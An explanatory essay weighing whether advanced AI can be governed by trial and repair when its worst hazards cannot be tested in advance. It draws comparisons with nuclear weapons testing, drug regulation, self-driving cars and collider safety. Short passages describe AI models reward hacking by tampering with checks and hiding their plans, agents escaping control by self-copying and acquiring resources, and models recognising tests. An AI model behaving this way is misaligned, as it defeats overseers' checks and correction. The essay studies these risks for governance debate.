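# Can technologies that cannot be tested in advance be governed by trial and repair?

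## The question and the argument behind it

People often make a dangerous technology safer by trial and repair. They put it into use, find its failures, fix them and keep using it. When a failure could be very large, they usually also investigate the risk beforehand. In 1942, physicists working towards the first atomic bomb asked whether it could start a fusion reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. As Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, Hans Bethe estimated that the chance was very low, and the first test explosion, in July 1945, showed that a bomb of that size did not start such a reaction.

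When a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) tests a model and finds it safe enough, the question of safety reopens with the next, stronger model, which may be able to do things that the weaker one could not. Larger bombs also reopened the question about the atmosphere, but physicists knew which nuclear reactions they had to measure. No comparable calculation for AI is widely accepted. According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, the physicist Max Tegmark has asked companies to calculate what he calls the Compton constant, the probability that people will lose control of a highly advanced AI. The name honours Arthur Compton, one of the physicists who weighed the risk to the atmosphere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists detailed threat models and estimates of uncertainty, which such a calculation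 would need, among the things that researchers still lack.

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons often focus on how far each technology can spread. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) find that the differences matter more than the similarities, in large part because tens of firms and countries develop AI, and because a government can notice reactors and centrifuges being moved far more easily than a file being copied. Whether a technology can be contained is a separate question from whether it can be tested, since it could be easy to contain and impossible to test, or the reverse.

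### The argument in five premises

A hazard is a way in which a technology could cause harm, whether or not it ever does. The worry about advanced AI concerns the largest hazards, and it rests on five premises:

1. Societies governed nuclear weapons and biological experiments tolerably well because people could test for the hazards, or rule them out, in advance.
2. Nobody can do this for the worst hazards of advanced AI.
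3. Without tests in advance, people can learn about those hazards only from failures in use.
4. Learning from failures suffices only if people survive the failures, notice them and repair the fault in time.
5. For advanced AI, these conditions may not hold.

If all five premises are true, trial and repair may not be enough to govern advanced AI. People who accept all five can still disagree about what to do instead.

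The first premise is a claim about history, and the warning about AI could hold without it. If governments never really tested the worst hazards of nuclear weapons and relied on secrecy, deterrence or luck, premises 2 to 5 would still stand. But the contrast between AI and all earlier technologies would be lost, and some of the older methods might then be worth copying.

Premise 2 covers only the worst hazards. Developers can test for many others, such as whether a chatbot gives wrong answers about medicines or whether the code it writes has security holes. A hazard is testable if people can establish its presence or size before general use, through trials or other evidence, without more expense or harm than they can bear. The physicists' calculation counts as such evidence, even though it was not a trial. Under this definition, premise 3 follows almost directly from premise 2, leaving room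 for dispute where evidence reduces the doubt about a hazard without removing it. Premise 3 also depends on the assumption that somebody builds the technology, because a society that declines to build it has no failures to learn from and does not need any.

The three conditions in premise 4 must all hold. People may survive a failure but never find its cause, or find the cause but not finish the repair before the next failure. The hardest case is an irrecoverable failure, after which those harmed can no longer correct the mistake. Premise 5, that the conditions *may* fail, is the most cautious of the five. Someone who thinks such a failure unlikely can still accept the premise; the disagreement is then about how much a society should give up to guard against it.

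### Testing before use and repair after use

Drug regulators combine testing before sale with repair afterward. Before a company may sell a new drug, it tests the drug on animals and then on increasingly large groups of volunteers. Once sales begin, doctors report side effects, and the regulator adds a warning to the label or takes the drug off the market.

Testing before use finds a fault while few people are exposed to it and while the people in charge can still refuse permission. But it mostly finds faults the testers looked for, and it can miss rare ones because the number of people tested is limited. A trial with 3,000 volunteers has roughly a three in four chance of showing no case of a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000. Repair after use can catch that reaction, because millions of patients make a far larger sample than any trial. It can also catch faults that nobody had imagined,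 but only after somebody has suffered them.

Testing before release and repair afterwards each make the other's shortcomings tolerable. A regulator can approve a drug on imperfect evidence because doctors will keep watching for harm, and doctors can take their time because trials have already screened out the drugs that poison one patient in ten. Without trials, safety would depend entirely on repair, and the first patients would become test subjects without having agreed to it, in much greater numbers than the volunteers in a trial. This would harm more people, but regulators could still learn from it, since patients fall ill one at a time and the sale can be stopped. The question about AI is what happens when testing before release is missing and the harm does not come in such small amounts.

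### What kind of thing an AI model is

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers that a program uses to turn an input, such as a question or a picture, into an output. Engineers *train* a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. An automatic procedure adjusts the numbers over a vast quantity of examples until the outputs come close to what the examples show. Engineers choose the examples and the procedure, and they can inspect every number in the trained model, but they cannot tell from the numbers what it will do in a new situation. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a short consensus paper by 25 researchers in *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) note that developers can so far test large models only by trial and error. They add that new capabilities appear without being programmed, and that developers often discover them only after release.

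Much recent progress comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring rule marks the attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to appear, as in choosing a new line of research. Its typical fault is that the score is only a proxy for what the developer wants. For example, a model scored on whether its code passes automatic checks may learn to tamper with the checks. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models also learned to obscure their plans to do it.

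An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. A model that answers questions can be easy to turn into an agent. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was not autonomous, but Bengio and colleagues point out that people quickly adapted it to browse the web, design and carry out chemistry experiments, and operate other software, including other AI models. An agent can do harm directly, whereas a faulty answer does harm only if somebody acts on it.

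Developers and outside bodies run *evaluations*, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluation measures performance on the tasks it includes, so different sets of tasks can produce different rankings. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads an index that several developers cite. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own set of 206 tasks. The difficulty is more serious for dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues hold that an evaluation can sometimes demonstrate such a capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that fails the test may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further improvement.

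*Release* is the point at which people outside the company can use a model, and it can be limited or open. OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Cyber model only to security customers it had approved. Other developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and Klyman and Piliero observe that little can then prevent its spread. A company can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. A model may also be in use for some time before its public release, because AI companies use their newest models in their own research.

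The worst hazard in most versions of the argument is *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. In one, training leaves an agent with a goal that its developers did not intend. The agent gains people's trust, acquires money or copies itself across computer networks, as computer worms already do, and by the time anyone tries to intervene, intervention no longer works. In the other, companies and governments gradually hand over important tasks because AI is faster and cheaper than staff, and they cut back on checking its decisions.

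The evidence that any of this would happen is thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) graded existing experiments by how well they measure what they set out to measure, and judged loss of control weakly plausible. The review attributes the weak grade to the immaturity of evaluation science and warns against reading it as a finding of low risk. A sceptic may see this as a claim that no result could count against, but someone who accepts premise 2 would expect the evidence to be this weak.

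### Capability and pace in late 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents independently completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to the company's own measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026). PYMNTS reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. AI models are weaker at judgement. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

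Pace also bears on the argument, through the words "in time" in premise 4. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. They concluded that development there, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. If that is right, and new models arrive correspondingly sooner, Anthropic has about half as long to find and repair one model's faults before the next is ready. Outsiders cannot check the figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts the wider picture of runaway progress. He uses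 data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does far worse on the untidy work inside those companies than the well-known test scores and forecasts suggest.

### The main positions

Some people would ban technologies that cannot be tested in advance. Michael Cohen and colleagues have proposed that governments bar developers from building the most capable planning agents. Tegmark argued for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in *Superintelligence*, a debate with the policy analyst Dean Ball on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

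The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued, about technology in general, that a society that waits for proof of safety gives up both a technology's benefits and the experience that would have made it safer. Those who trust learning by use follow this argument. They tend to dispute premise 5 or answer that refusing a technology has its own dangers.

Supporters of staged development would let work continue under conditions that tighten as capabilities grow. Bengio and colleagues want companies to commit in advance to specific safety measures if specific dangerous capabilities appear. They also want developers to carry the burden of proof by presenting a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic,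 has called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures can catch up. The third premise matters most for this group, because their plan depends on evidence that falls short of a test but is available before a failure.

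## What makes a hazard testable

Premise 2 states that nobody can test for, or otherwise rule out, the worst hazards of advanced AI in advance. Whether it is true depends on what a test has to achieve. A trial can establish the presence or size of a hazard before general use when five conditions hold:

1. People can produce the harm on purpose, at small scale. A carmaker that wants to know how crashes injure passengers can drive one car, with dummies in the seats, into a wall. Nobody can shut down a small part of an ocean current to learn what greenhouse gases might do to the whole.
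2. The test resembles real use. As the physicist Alvin Weinberg observed in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), makers of jet engines customarily build a full-size prototype and work out its faults. Nobody builds a trial copy of the Aswan Dam, and waiting to see how it aged could take 100 years.
3. Testers can run enough trials for the failure rate that matters. A machine can slam a car door 100,000 times in a few weeks. If a type of reactor melts down once in ten million years of operation, no test programme will reveal it.
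4. People can survive the worst result of the test. An engine that explodes on a test stand costs its maker an engine. The physicists of 1942 could not simply try out whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, because a bad result would have left nobody to record it.
5. The thing behaves the same whether or not somebody is testing it. A steel beam does. Volkswagen's diesel cars did not, because their software detected the official emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. Some AI models can also recognise a test.

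These conditions often conflict. Making a test small and safe enough to survive usually makes it less like real use, with a dummy in place of the passenger or a mouse in place of the patient. Testers accept the substitute when they have good reason to think the result will apply to real use, such as a well-established theory or a long record of comparing dummies with injured people.

Testability comes in degrees. A drug trial can measure a common side effect and still miss a rare one. When a result is rough because there were too few trials, paying for more can improve it. It is a worse problem if the technology behaves differently under test, because further trials may only repeat the same false result.

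### Questions that science cannot answer

Weinberg was mostly concerned with cases where nobody can run enough trials. He coined the word *trans-science* for questions of fact that people can state in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was the effect of very low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the rate of mutation in mice. At the time, regulators accepted a yearly dose of about 150 millirems for people living near a nuclear plant. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the dose, 150 millirems would raise the rate of mutation in mice by half of one per cent. To detect such a small increase with 95 per cent confidence, an experimenter would need about 8 billion mice. Even at 60 per cent confidence, the experiment would take 195 million.

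Weinberg acknowledged some indirect evidence. Some experiments suggested that the effect falls faster than the dose, which would make low doses less harmful than simple proportion implies. But those experiments also relied on extrapolation from high doses to low ones, so he considered them only suggestive.

Weinberg's other main example was a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers estimate its probability by drawing a tree of the component failures that could lead to it and combining the failure rates of the parts, many of which they have tested. The estimates were around one in ten million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted them, partly because nobody could prove that the tree included every way a reactor can fail. To check the figure directly, somebody would have to build, say, 1,000 reactors, run them for 10,000 years and count the accidents.

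Experts can agree on what an accident would do without being able to test whether it could happen. Weinberg described a boiling-water reactor in which every safety rod fails just as the turbine trips. Experts agree that a catastrophe would follow unless the operators had further counter-measures. They disagree about whether all the rods could ever fail together, and no affordable experiment would settle the question.

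Engineers can sometimes make such a question matter less without answering it. While experts argued over the limit on radioactive emissions, designers found ways to build reactors that emitted at most a hundredth of the permitted amount, and regulators began to lower the limit. Nobody had measured the harm from emissions at the old limit, but few people still had a reason to care about it.

Weinberg also counted predictions about a particular person as trans-science, such as President Kennedy's estimate of what Khrushchev would do in the Cuban missile crisis. An AI model only partly fits this category. Its developers cannot calculate its response to a new problem either, but they can copy it exactly and run it on the same problem thousands of times, which is impossible with a person.

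### How many trials are enough

After n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without a particular complication can claim with the same confidence that its rate is below about 1 in 100, but can't claim that it is zero.

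If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5 per cent, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, taking logarithms gives np ≈ 3.0, and hence the rule p ≈ 3/n.

The rule can also be used to calculate how long a test must run. Designers of life-critical systems such as aircraft controls may aim for no more than one failure in a billion hours. To support that claim, a single unit would have to run without failing for about 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand units running side by side would need more than three centuries, and one failure would lengthen the test by more than half.

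In the RAND Corporation study *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the same calculation to find how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they are no more dangerous than human drivers in the United States. The distance depends heavily on the kind of harm. The last column assumes a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

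| Harm | Human drivers, per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 1 month |

The same car is therefore testable for crashes but, with a fleet of that size, hardly for deaths. Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20 per cent lower, the fleet would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years, to show it reliably.

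Ten thousand cars on the same schedule would cover 275 million miles in only about six weeks. But a company with 10,000 cars on the road has, for most purposes, already put them into general use, so the evidence comes too late to inform that decision. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommend pilot studies, other testing methods such as simulation, and regulations that change as evidence arrives.

The arithmetic also holds only if the thing under test stays the same. If a developer rewrites the software after 200 million miles, those miles are evidence about the old version, and somebody has to judge how much they show about the new one. AI companies face the same problem each time they replace a model.

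### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers had worked through this problem for aerospace software more than twenty years earlier. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that Kalra and Paddock mentioned neither of the two main papers on it. Butler and Finelli (1993) wrote one of them at NASA, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. The first failure would take more than a million years to appear with one copy of the program on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

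Butler and Finelli then examined two ways of avoiding the wait. The first was to use the results of earlier repairs to predict when a program will be good enough. Programmers normally test a program until it fails, repair the fault and test again, and the failure rate drops with each repair. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement. But the faults that survive longest are those that hardly ever cause a failure, so trial and repair slows down as the program improves. Finding the twenty-third fault alone would take more than 300,000 years.

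Alternatively, separate teams can each write a version of the program, and the system can use the answer that most versions give. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But people who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson, whose experiment Butler and Finelli discuss, ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Testers who cannot assume independence have to look for shared failures directly, which again requires the million-year test.

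The other paper, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), covers a wider range of evidence, including models of a system's structure and informal arguments from good engineering practice. Combining several kinds of evidence seemed to support a stronger claim than any one kind alone, but still not a strong enough one. They concluded that nobody yet had a way to demonstrate ultra-high reliability in systems that rely on complex software. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood later described the scientifically justifiable levels of reliability as "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability by statistical testing, yet highly recommends such testing for the most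 critical software.

Software may be extremely reliable even if nobody can show this in advance. Butler and Finelli warned in 1993 that, without a major change in methods, serious disasters would almost certainly become more frequent. Airline travel has instead become safer since then. The sociologist John Downer attributes this largely to long experience in service and cautious changes to proven designs.

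Some software is also much easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that has to respond only once a day, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, would need about 1.3 years of testing rather than a million years. AI developers have a similar advantage because they can run many copies of a model at once. For them, making each trial resemble real use is often harder than running enough trials.

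### Ruling out a hazard without a trial

People can sometimes rule out a hazard that they could never safely test. When physicists built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in the United States, and later the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, critics asked whether the collisions might create something that would destroy the Earth and kill everyone on it. The candidates included a black hole and a clump of *strange matter*, a hypothetical substance that might convert any ordinary matter it touched into more of itself.

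The main reassurance about collider safety comes from cosmic rays, particles from space that constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars, many with far more energy than a collider can supply. These collisions have in effect tested the hazard a vast number of times, and the Moon has survived. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes this argument and a complication. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, whatever it creates moves off at great speed and has little chance to react with anything. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the products may be slow enough to do damage.

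Physicists who assessed RHIC therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any strange matter from those collisions would eventually slow down and end up inside newly forming stars, where it could make them explode. The physicists used the observed number of exploding stars to calculate that RHIC's chance of making a dangerous clump was below two in a billion for each year it ran.

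RHIC had been running for five years when the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument that Earth's survival showed the collider was safe. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see a surviving Earth even if disasters of the kind feared at RHIC destroyed most planets. Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The experts had missed the mistake, but it did no harm because the new figure was lower than the old one.

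Giddings and Mangano (2008) give three arguments that black holes made at the LHC would not endanger the Earth, each of which applies even if the one before it fails. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would decay almost at once. If they did not, they would probably carry an electric charge, and the Earth would long ago have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays, without harm. If they were both stable and uncharged, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

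Comparison with nature can work for other technologies too. Weinberg and Howard Adler proposed in 1978 that people need not worry about a man-made exposure, such as extra radiation, if it is small compared with a natural one that living things have always faced. Advanced AI has no obvious natural counterpart that has existed for billions of years, so ruling out its hazards without a trial will require some other kind of evidence.

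### How far to trust a very small number

A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives that figure on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord and colleagues show how much this assumption matters. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument holds. Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The case where the argument holds then adds about one in a billion to the overall risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The overall risk is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

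A one in a thousand chance that an argument is flawed is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The strange-matter argument for RHIC needed about 30 steps, and a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to a 0.3 per cent chance of error overall. The underlying theory can also be incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because physicists did not yet know that radioactivity heats it from within.

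More extreme figures are even harder to take literally. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses a talk in which Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40. No chain of human reasoning is that reliable, so the number describes how safe the LHC is if the physics is right and does not account for the chance that the physics is wrong.

Nobody knows how to estimate one term in the formula, the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues acknowledge this and use illustrative numbers. For the LHC, they suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw. The chance of destroying the Earth, given a flaw, would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they think it would be overconfident to assume this without a substantive argument. A physicist could answer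 that the chance may well be that low, because the end of the Earth is a very specific outcome and most mistakes in a safety argument would leave the planet intact. The formula does not settle this dispute, though it correctly identifies the probability in question.

It can also seem to forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects dropping a pencil to the end of the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel. Where a plausible mechanism exists, they recommend adding arguments that do not depend on the same assumptions, as Giddings and Mangano did, and asking separate teams to look for errors.

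### Untestable, unpredicted, improbable, unfalsifiable

People sometimes call a hazard untestable when they mean that nobody foresaw it, that it is very unlikely, or that no evidence could count against it. In *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, the risk analyst Epstein separates some of these meanings for accidents without precedent. Some are accidents nobody had imagined, some arise when familiar events coincide in an unfamiliar way, and some are accidents people had imagined but dismissed as too unlikely to deserve attention.

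An unpredicted hazard may be easy to test for. Ord and colleagues mention a search routine in the standard library of the programming language Java that contained a fault for nine years before anyone found it. The fault appeared only with very large lists, and a programmer who thought to try one could have exposed it. By contrast, many people have predicted loss of control, but nobody knows how to test for it fully.

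A hazard can be improbable and still testable. The organisers of a lottery know the odds of winning without holding it millions of times, because they can count the tickets. An untestable hazard can also be quite likely. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. Those figures are contested expert judgements, but the lack of a test is not evidence that the true figure is low or high. If each release of a powerful model carried a one in ten chance of disaster, about 30 releases would probably reveal the risk, but only through a disaster that people might not survive.

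A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it. The estimate that reactors suffer one catastrophic accident in ten million years of operation is falsifiable, since two such accidents in a decade among a few hundred reactors would all but refute it. But people cannot test the estimate before they depend on the reactors. The prediction that people will lose control of advanced AI is also falsifiable. Decades of living safely with AI systems far more capable than people would count heavily against it, but that evidence would arrive only after everyone had taken the risk.

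Someone who believes the prediction can still make it unfalsifiable by treating a model's bad behaviour in a test as proof of danger and its good behaviour as proof that it recognised the test. To avoid this, they have to state in advance which results would lower their estimate of the risk.

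## What was tested in nuclear weapons, and what was not

Premise 1, that people could test for the hazards or rule them out in advance, is largely true of a single bomb. It is less true of an arsenal stored for decades, and it is false of nuclear war, because nobody can fight one as a test.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan traces the wartime worry to the physicist Edward Teller, who suggested that the heat of the bomb might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and release enough energy to fuse more nitrogen. Hans Bethe made a first estimate, and Emil Konopinski then did a more careful calculation at Los Alamos. Bethe said in a 1991 interview that his only worry at the first test, Trinity, was that the bomb might not go off.

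Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report, LA-602, in August 1946, a year after Trinity. They compared the energy that very hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose. Nitrogen nuclei repel one another, but at a high enough temperature some collide fast enough to fuse. The rate at which each nucleus gains energy is then proportional to

n × ⟨σv⟩ × Q

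where n is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a given volume, σ is the cross-section (the size of the target that one nucleus presents to another), v is the speed at which they meet, and Q is the energy from each fusion. The angle brackets denote an average over all collisions at a given temperature.

Meanwhile, the nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays when they swerve past a nucleus. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes instead of heating more nitrogen. The three physicists called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the "safety factor". Fusion can spread through the air only if this factor is below 1.

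Wiescher and Langanke explain that the safety factor shrinks as the temperature rises. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, an essay that works through the report, puts the factor's lowest value at 1.6. The factor falls that low only at around 100 billion degrees, whereas a bomb heats the surrounding air to a few million.

The margin of 1.6 is a cautious estimate, because the three physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that two nitrogen nuclei fuse every time they touch, which gave a cross-section of about 2 barns (a barn is a unit of area used in nuclear physics). The essay puts the real figure below 1 barn, which by itself would at least double the margin. They also assumed that every fusion releases the maximum possible energy, and the figure of 1.6 leaves out another way that hot electrons lose energy to light.

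The reaction would also need a large hot region, because the most energetic particles from nitrogen fusion travel about 57 metres in air and would carry energy out of a smaller one. The essay estimates that heating a sphere of that radius enough would have taken about 100 million times Trinity's energy. The largest bomb ever exploded, a Soviet device of 1961, was about 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity.

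Because the failure could not have been repaired, the calculation had to come before any trial. Even a harmless explosion would have shown only that bombs of about that size were safe, because hotter explosions have a smaller safety factor. Bethe (1946) therefore called for a new analysis before the test of any improved bomb. He also cited ordinary stars, whose centres are about 20 times as hot as the air around a bomb and contain the same elements, which burn there over millions of years instead of exploding. He treated this only as supporting evidence because the temperatures inside stars were partly theoretical.

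The argument still had gaps. Before Trinity, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure this in the early 1950s, and the results confirmed that the physicists had been cautious. Wiescher and Langanke also identify a reaction that LA-602 left out. Neutrons from the bombs turned nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon, and by the 1960s the tests had doubled its concentration in the atmosphere. This reaction could not ignite anything, but LA-602's list of reactions was incomplete without it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a fusion reaction under any circumstances.

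Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, has compared the race to build AI with physicists who thought they might ignite the atmosphere and tested the bomb anyway. The essay on LA-602 replies that this part of the story is entirely false, because the physicists had first ruled out the danger by calculation. The essay is closer to the truth than Zhao's version, but it overstates how complete the evidence was in 1945.

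The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) found no basis for this figure in LA-602, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up. The physicists reassured themselves by showing that energy losses exceed gains, without calculating a probability. Tegmark asks AI companies for a Compton constant, but the Manhattan Project does not seem to have produced one.

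### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test codenamed Castle Bravo. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives the predicted yield as 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.) The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The error concerned the lithium in the fuel. About 40 per cent of it was lithium-6, which the designers expected to produce fusion fuel, and the rest was lithium-7. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of collider risk, reports that the scientists' yield model left out the lithium-7 reaction. In the explosion, fast neutrons split lithium-7 into helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses very readily. Warrior Maven's *Those Who Witnessed Castle Bravo Looked Into Armageddon* calls this the "tritium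 bonus".

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted an upper limit, so their conclusion could still hold even if many of their estimates were wrong. Bravo's designers were trying to predict the most likely yield, and the actual yield was about twice the top of their range.

Radioactive debris from the Bravo test fell over 7,000 square miles, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Castle Bravo* (2017). It reached inhabited islands within hours, and the authorities evacuated the atolls of Rongerik, Rongelap and Utirik. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's history of the test describes it as the only American nuclear test that caused prompt harm to civilians. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, and one of its crew later died.

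Some of the harm took decades to appear. The National Security Archive cites an estimate by the National Cancer Institute that fallout from American tests might account for 55 per cent of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae. Rongelap's people went home in 1957 but left again in 1985, after learning that the atoll was still contaminated.

The task force running the tests greatly widened the danger zone for the rest of the series. Yields remained difficult to predict. Sonicbomb's *Operation Castle* reports that two of the bombs tested that spring yielded more than twice what was predicted, while another, codenamed Koon, yielded far less than predicted. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) describes worldwide outrage and pressure for a test ban. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to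 stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and moved their tests underground.

Bravo supports premise 1 in that the test exposed an error in the theory, which the designers could then correct. But the people of Rongelap suffered the kind of harm that tests exist to prevent. A laboratory measurement of how lithium-7 responds to fast neutrons might have revealed the error without a bomb. The country that ran the test could easily survive its worst result, which fell on people who had no say in it.

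### Certifying weapons without exploding them

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in 1992. Since then, its weapons laboratories have had to judge whether ageing weapons would still work and remain safe in storage without setting one off. Engineers take some weapons apart each year and look for corrosion, cracks and other changes. Physicists use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium in experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, and use powerful lasers to fuse tiny amounts of fuel. The laboratories combine the results in computer simulations to predict how the whole weapon would behave.

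The laboratories then compare margins with uncertainties. A hydrogen bomb has two stages, and the first has to release enough energy to set off the second. The margin, M, is the energy the first stage is expected to release minus the minimum the second stage needs. The uncertainty, U, covers possible errors in both figures. The laboratories want M/U to be comfortably above 1. If the second stage needs 5 kilotons, the simulation predicts 8, and the uncertainty is 2, then the margin is 3 and M/U is 1.5. If ageing reduced the prediction to 6.5 kilotons, M/U would drop to 0.75, and the laboratory could no longer vouch for the weapon without replacing parts or finding better evidence.

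This method depends on the more than one thousand nuclear explosions that the United States carried out before it stopped testing. Scientists check a simulation by seeing whether it reproduces the results of old tests, and they are most confident about weapons close to a tested design. The uncertainty estimate is also only as reliable as the model used to calculate it. If Bravo's designers had calculated M/U from a model without the lithium-7 reaction, U would not have reflected the omission.

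The old data also give the United States an advantage over countries that tested less. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that specialists expect other countries to resume full tests if the United States does, which would give them a chance to catch up.

In October 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the order was ambiguous. The Energy Department tests the weapons, and already does so in many ways. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions, while others thought he meant tests of missiles and other delivery systems.

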